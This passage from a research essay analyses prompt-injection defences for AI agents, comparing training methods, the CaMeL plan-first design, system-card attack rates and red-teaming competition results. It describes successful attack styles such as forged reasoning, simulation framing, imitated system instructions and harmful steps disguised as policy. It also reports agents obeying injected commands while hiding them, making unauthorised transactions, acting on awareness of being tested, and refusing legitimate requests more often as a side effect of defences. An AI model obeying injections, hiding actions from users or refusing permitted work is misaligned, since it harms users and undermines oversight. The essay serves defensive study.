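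PIPETTE's training deals with this by grading individual words. The developer knows where the injected command is during training, so the program can score the agent's own output under two hints, one to ignore the command and one to follow it. It rewards words that are more likely under the first hint and penalises those more likely under the second. The agent also learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned action serves a goal the user authorised.

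Qwen3-4B then completed 65.0% of clean tasks, slightly more than before any training, and attacks from fixed lists succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. But in one test with adaptive attacks, the larger Qwen3.6-27B finished 87.5% of its users' tasks, down from 97.5%.

The IH-Challenge results show that a score for resistance alone can mislead. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalize needless refusal, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness on sensitive but legitimate requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. In signal detection terms, much of the extra robustness probably came from a greater readiness to refuse rather than better judgement.

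Ordinary tests of usefulness can miss another drawback. In SecAlign's example, the answer about dinosaurs is harmless but counts as wrong, which is right for a user who wants only a Python function. But if every training pair treats instructions in the data as something to ignore, the model may learn that they never count and then fail a user who asks it to work through a to-do list. StruQ and ASIDE build the same assumption into the input format. Both papers measure usefulness mostly by the quality of answers to general requests, which is unlikely to reveal the problem. PIPETTE's second check handles the to-do list better because it is based on what the user authorised, not where the words appeared.

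### Fixing the actions before reading

All of these remedies still rely on the model to respond correctly after it has read the stranger's text. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on this much less. As He and colleagues describe it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, a short program that sets out which tools to use. A second model reads the untrusted pages and extracts what the plan needs, but has no access to tools. If the plan for summarising a page contains no step that sends email, text on the page cannot add one.

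In tests on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack from 33.3% to 1.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 61.9% to 57.7% without an attack and from 44.5% to 37.1% under attack. This loss comes partly from tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds, since a plan written in advance can't easily allow for that.

This success provides almost no evidence about why models obey injected instructions. A planning model willing to obey any stranger would write the same plan as a loyal one, because it never reads the stranger's text. The reading model may mistake a command on the page for its user's, or lose track of which text is data, but it has no tool for sending the file. An agent with any of the three faults would be about equally safe, so a developer can't tell from the low attack rate which fault the model has. Nor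 are the sensible plans evidence that the model's values are sound, because only the user is asking it for anything while it plans.

A developer who can set the agent's plan in advance may not need to know which explanation is right. But some users want the agent to take its next steps from what it reads, as when they ask it to deal with whatever is on a shared to-do list. Because the system can't choose its actions before reading the list, it must either ask the user to approve each item or let a model judge which items the user would want done, and that model can fail in any of the three ways.

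## Attack tests on released models and what the pattern of failures shows

Developers attack their own models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These models are stronger than most in the experiments described so far and have had far more training against injection, so their remaining failures are a better guide to the problems that training doesn't solve.

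The 2026 results are good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks planted in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests, tried 1,810 of its attacks on both models. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes results similar to or better than Claude Opus 5's on every injection test it reports.

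According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. A model that could be hijacked in 2.3% of such scenarios would still resist all 129 about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't prove immunity. Digital Applied's (2026) review of the Claude Fable 5 system card reports that adaptive attacks on that model as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

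These figures shouldn't all be ranked against each other. Gray Swan alone has three different attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The model obeyed 0.5% of attempts in the company's public competition and 2.5% of a selection of attacks that had already beaten at least one model. On a separate benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. These tests chose their attacks differently and didn't all count success in the same way. Each row of the table below compares two models on one test, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

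| Test | Reported by | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks in outside material, per attempt | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's test of Anthropic's models, within 15 attempts | The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
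| Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Low attack success rates deserve some suspicion because earlier ones did not hold up against new attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injection. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

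Each attack ran in a loop in which an attacker proposed a text, saw what the target did, scored the result and revised the text. The attacker could be a program that follows the model's internal gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or a person. The human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

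Two of the defences assume that injected text distracts a model from its user's request. Spotlighting uses special markers to emphasise trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. One attack that beat prompt sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to take before finishing the user's task. A model could remember its task and still obey this injection, because its mistake is about what the task requires. Repeating the request should have helped more if distraction were the main cause of obedience.

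The researchers also attacked StruQ and MetaSecAlign (a later version of SecAlign), which both train a model to ignore commands in data. Against StruQ, the attack succeeded in every case they tried. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate on a standard set of agent tasks rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Most attempts by the attacker trained with reinforcement learning imitated instructions from the system. StruQ's software deletes forged markers from the data, so the imitation against StruQ had to work through ordinary words, as Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion would predict.

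This supports the explanation that the models fail to recognise their principal, but it shows only that imitating authority is enough to make them obey. An optimising attacker settles on whatever works, and other methods might work too. The injected command against StruQ, like the one in SecAlign's main test, was only to print a set word.

Four other defences were detectors, separate programs that scan text for attacks. The search program beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless and didn't try to cancel the user's request. One presented deleting a file as a routine step under company policy. Such a statement could be true, so whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user has allowed. A detector that sees only the text can't catch it without also flagging many honest messages.

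*The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately gives attackers large resources, including more time and feedback than real ones may have, on the principle that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware isn't secure. An attacker can also practise elsewhere before attacking the real target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model of that name that attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent, then used them on the real one, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

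### What happened in the public competition

Dziemian and colleagues designed their competition so that agents could not easily withstand attacks by luck. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes across 41 scenarios. The agent used tools, such as those of a shop or a hospital, in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in 8. Participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

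The harmful actions were closely related to the agent's job. For example, one attack had to make an agent checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Rashidi's experiment did not show whether agents reject an injected command or merely pass over it as irrelevant. An agent sorting email has less reason to find this command irrelevant, so the competition's results are better evidence of whether a model recognises that a command has no authority.

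About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they faced. These figures would be higher if the agent's reply did not have to hide the attack. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but its reply met the other requirements in only about a quarter of those.

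A model that obeys any instruction would be expected to keep quiet when the attacker tells it to. Opus often carried out the injected action but left a clue for the user, which better fits a model that mistook the action for part of its job and had no reason to hide it. This evidence is weak because some participants may not have asked for secrecy, or may have asked badly.

The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked against a Claude or GPT model generally worked against it again at least half the time. If Opus 4.5 failed at random in 0.5% of attempts, an attack that had worked once would have only about a 0.5% chance of working again. So these models have stable weaknesses to particular texts, and only a small part of the failures can be explained by the version of the competence explanation in which a model decides correctly and then slips.

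In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If each developer's model had memorised a different list of attacks, we would expect more attacks to beat Opus but fail on a model that had memorised them. The pattern looks more like a common scale of difficulty, with each model resisting attacks up to a different point. However, developers may also have trained on much the same well-known attacks, which would produce a similar scale.

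One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. The attacks described the situation as a simulation and presented the attacker's text as the simulation's controls. Dziemian and colleagues think this led models to treat the text as privileged instructions from the system, but it could also work by making the harm seem unreal. In the earlier formula, the first effect would raise *p*, the agent's credence that the command is authorised, and the second would lower *H*, the harm it expects. Only the first would be a mistake about the model's principal.

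The competition results don't suggest that one kind of disguise explains most failures. Forged reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%. Telling the agent to drop its safety checks succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment 4.0%. These rates are all close to the 3.2% average. Threats shouldn't help much if the model's only problem is that it misidentifies who is speaking, but a typical attack combined about four strategies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one of them. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have changed how they responded to forged reasoning.

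### Whether more capable models resist better

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, found that more capable models were easier to inject on text tasks. One reason may be that when a weak model tries to obey an injected instruction and fails, the failure counts as resistance.

This relation had disappeared by the time of the competition. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.3). Even if the correlation were real, capability would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success.

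Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, however, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones, with rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI's next generation of models didn't repeat that order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol, the least resistant, scored highest of the three on a professional health test, and Luna, the most resistant, scored lowest. The differences in attack success are too small to support much of a conclusion.

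The gaps between developers are more informative. Similarly capable models built on similar principles fail at different rates, so something in each developer's training must matter a good deal. Dziemian and colleagues reach the same view. This weighs against explaining the failures by general ability or architecture alone, for example by saying that next-token predictors cannot separate commands from data. But it doesn't favour the values explanation over the principal explanation, since training could change a model's willingness to serve strangers, its knowledge of the rule or its ability to recognise the speaker.

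Training a model specifically to resist injection isn't enough either. SecAlign-70B, which had such training, was one of the open-weight models in the competition, and these generally resisted less well than Claude and GPT.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Success rates over repeated attempts show more than a single-attempt rate does. For Opus 4.5 on the separate Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the earlier formula for repeated attempts would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The reported rates are lower, especially after a hundred attempts.

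The meaning of the gap depends on what the benchmark measures. For Gray Swan's newer benchmark, OpenAI defines the figure as the probability of at least one successful attack within a given number of attempts, averaged across the behaviours tested. If Gray Swan averaged the older results in the same way, scenarios in which no attack ever succeeds would hold the average down however many attempts the attacker made.

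Anthropic calls the older benchmark Agent Red Teaming. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of later results, reports that it has 19 scenarios. In a hypothetical case, Opus 4.5 is vulnerable in 12 of them, with a 7.4% chance of failing at each attempt, and immune in the other 7.

| Attempts | The same 4.7% chance in every scenario | 12 of 19 scenarios vulnerable | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
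| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.1% | 63% |

This simple picture fits the reported figures almost exactly, though other mixtures could fit them too. Scenarios are unlikely to divide so neatly into immune and vulnerable for any real model, but if the definition is right, the model must be more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

The figures therefore rule out a tendency to slip equally often in every scenario, which agrees with the reruns in the competition. They also fit poorly with a strong drive to comply. An agent with such a drive might refuse in the scenarios where the harm is greatest, but it should obey most attempts in the others. In this reconstruction, Opus still resisted about 93% of attempts in the scenarios where it was vulnerable. Its failures there depended on something that varied between attempts while the harm stayed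 the same, most obviously the attacker's wording.

If each attempt used an attack drawn at random, the curve would look the same whether 7.4% of the attacks worked every time or every attack worked 7.4% of the time. The vulnerable scenarios may also have had the longest inputs, the most believable claims of permission or the least resemblance to the model's training, and each of those would support a different explanation.

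### Why the same model fails more in one setting

Claude Opus 4.6 shows the sharpest contrast between settings. SuperAlign, a secondary source for Anthropic's figures, reports a 0% attack success rate after 200 attempts on a constrained coding agent. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so here too the failures seem to have clustered in some scenarios, with none in others.

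The same weights produced both results, so an indiscriminate drive to obey should have appeared in both. The results may differ because a coding agent receives a file's contents as text under a tool tag, while a screen agent receives a picture. An advertisement, the site's own buttons and a message from another person can all appear in that picture without separate tags. This makes it harder to tell who wrote which words, which would favour either the competence or the principal explanation.

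But screens aren't harder for every model. Across all models in the competition, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82%), followed by screens (3.13%) and coding (2.51%), although Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 both did worse on screens than with tools (16.2% against 8.9% for Gemini, and 1.1% against 0.6% for Opus). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models resisted attacks best in coding because the conversations came from real coding sessions and may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, the difference between settings reflects how much practice each model has had in each one more than how hard it is to identify a speaker.

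### Memorised attacks or recognised authority

The improvement from 2025 to 2026 could be due to models learning to recognize more attacks or getting better at judging whose commands count. Ye and colleagues had expected the first, and some of the newer evidence supports them.

OpenAI has trained its recent models against automated attackers such as GPT-Red. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of forged-reasoning attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI had reduced the success rate to below 10% by GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a model can learn to resist a class of attack once its developer has found it, but not how well it would resist a class nobody has found.

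GPT-6 Astra also improved by different amounts on the two tests. Sol's failure rate was about 18 times Astra's on OpenAI's own automated attacks, but only about three times Astra's on Gray Swan's collection. Part of the gain may be specific to the style of the attacker used in training, which would help explain the difference. Part of the difference also comes from how Gray Swan's figure is measured, since it counts a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeds. A scenario can therefore add almost as much to the failure rate as before even if each attempt is now much less likely to succeed, so the figure understates progress per attempt.

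Gray Swan's attacks may not be entirely new to the models either. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, to help it improve them, and the organisers build their benchmarks from attacks collected in such contests. A developer that trained on the attacks it received could make its models fail less often on later benchmarks without making them more resistant to attacks in general.

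Other results suggest real recognition. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and that the company tests GPT-Red in environments held out from training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model that resists such a capable attacker in unfamiliar settings has learned more than a list of phrases, although it may still have learned this attacker's habits.

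Some models that resist injection better also refuse their users more often, as we would expect if they had merely become more suspicious of certain content. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate requests in tests related to cybersecurity. A greater general readiness to refuse can't explain the results for Opus 5.5, however, which resisted injection at least as well as Opus 5. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. OpenAI likewise found that its training against GPT-Red left ordinary abilities intact.

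OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they came across a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. Injected instructions usually come from a hostile web page rather than from other agents, so this looks like a rule carrying over to a new case. However, the designers had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, and if they used Sol to do this, it would exaggerate Astra's advantage.

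Astra may also resist because it is generally more careful about consequential actions. OpenAI trained it to be cautious with them and to follow a policy on when to ask for approval. Without being shown that policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, compared with 38.0% for Sol. An agent that checks before every payment will stop an injected payment even if it thinks the command came from its user. It would score well on these benchmarks, which concentrate on theft, destruction and similar harm, without being any better at recognising its principal.

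Showing Sol the approval policy cut its unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. These tests weren't specifically about injection, but like the sentence Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian added, they show that a released model can have the ability to stay within its authority without having been told clearly where that authority ends.

Awareness of being tested complicates all of these readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's audits found signs in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts, and 32% of Opus 5 transcripts, that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The audits covered behaviour in general, so the rate in injection tests may differ. But a web page containing an obvious attack is easy to recognise as a test, and a model that ignores the command for that reason might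 obey a similar one in an ordinary inbox.

The signal detection test gives a model the same command from its user and from a web page. Researchers could extend it by varying the wording too, to distinguish a model that has memorised known attacks from one that recognises who has authority to instruct it. The command should ask for something a user might reasonably want, such as uploading a file. Half the requests would use wording typical of known attacks, and the other half wording unlike anything in the model's training.

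| Who gives the command | Wording typical of known attacks | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's web page | The model ignores it on either reading | A model that memorised attacks obeys; one that recognises authority ignores it |
| The user | A model that memorised attacks refuses; one that recognises authority carries it out | The model carries it out on either reading |

Current system cards mostly cover the top left of this table, and adaptive attacks add some evidence about the top right. Tests for needless refusal partly cover the bottom row, but they use different requests, so the rates can't be compared directly. Tests should also include a harmless version of the action, because a model that is only cautious about consequential actions would stop at an injected payment but could still follow an injected request to answer in another language, while a model that recognises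 who has authority to instruct it would ignore both.

A developer could test a finished model on attacks invented after its training ended, and report the results separately from those for older attacks in the same scenarios. If the model has only learned past attacks, it should resist the new ones much less often, provided they aren't harder. The developer could check whether they are harder by testing an earlier model on both sets. The developer could also publish the model's success rate for each scenario, without releasing the text of the attacks, to show whether the remaining failures cluster where attackers can imitate a principal most convincingly.
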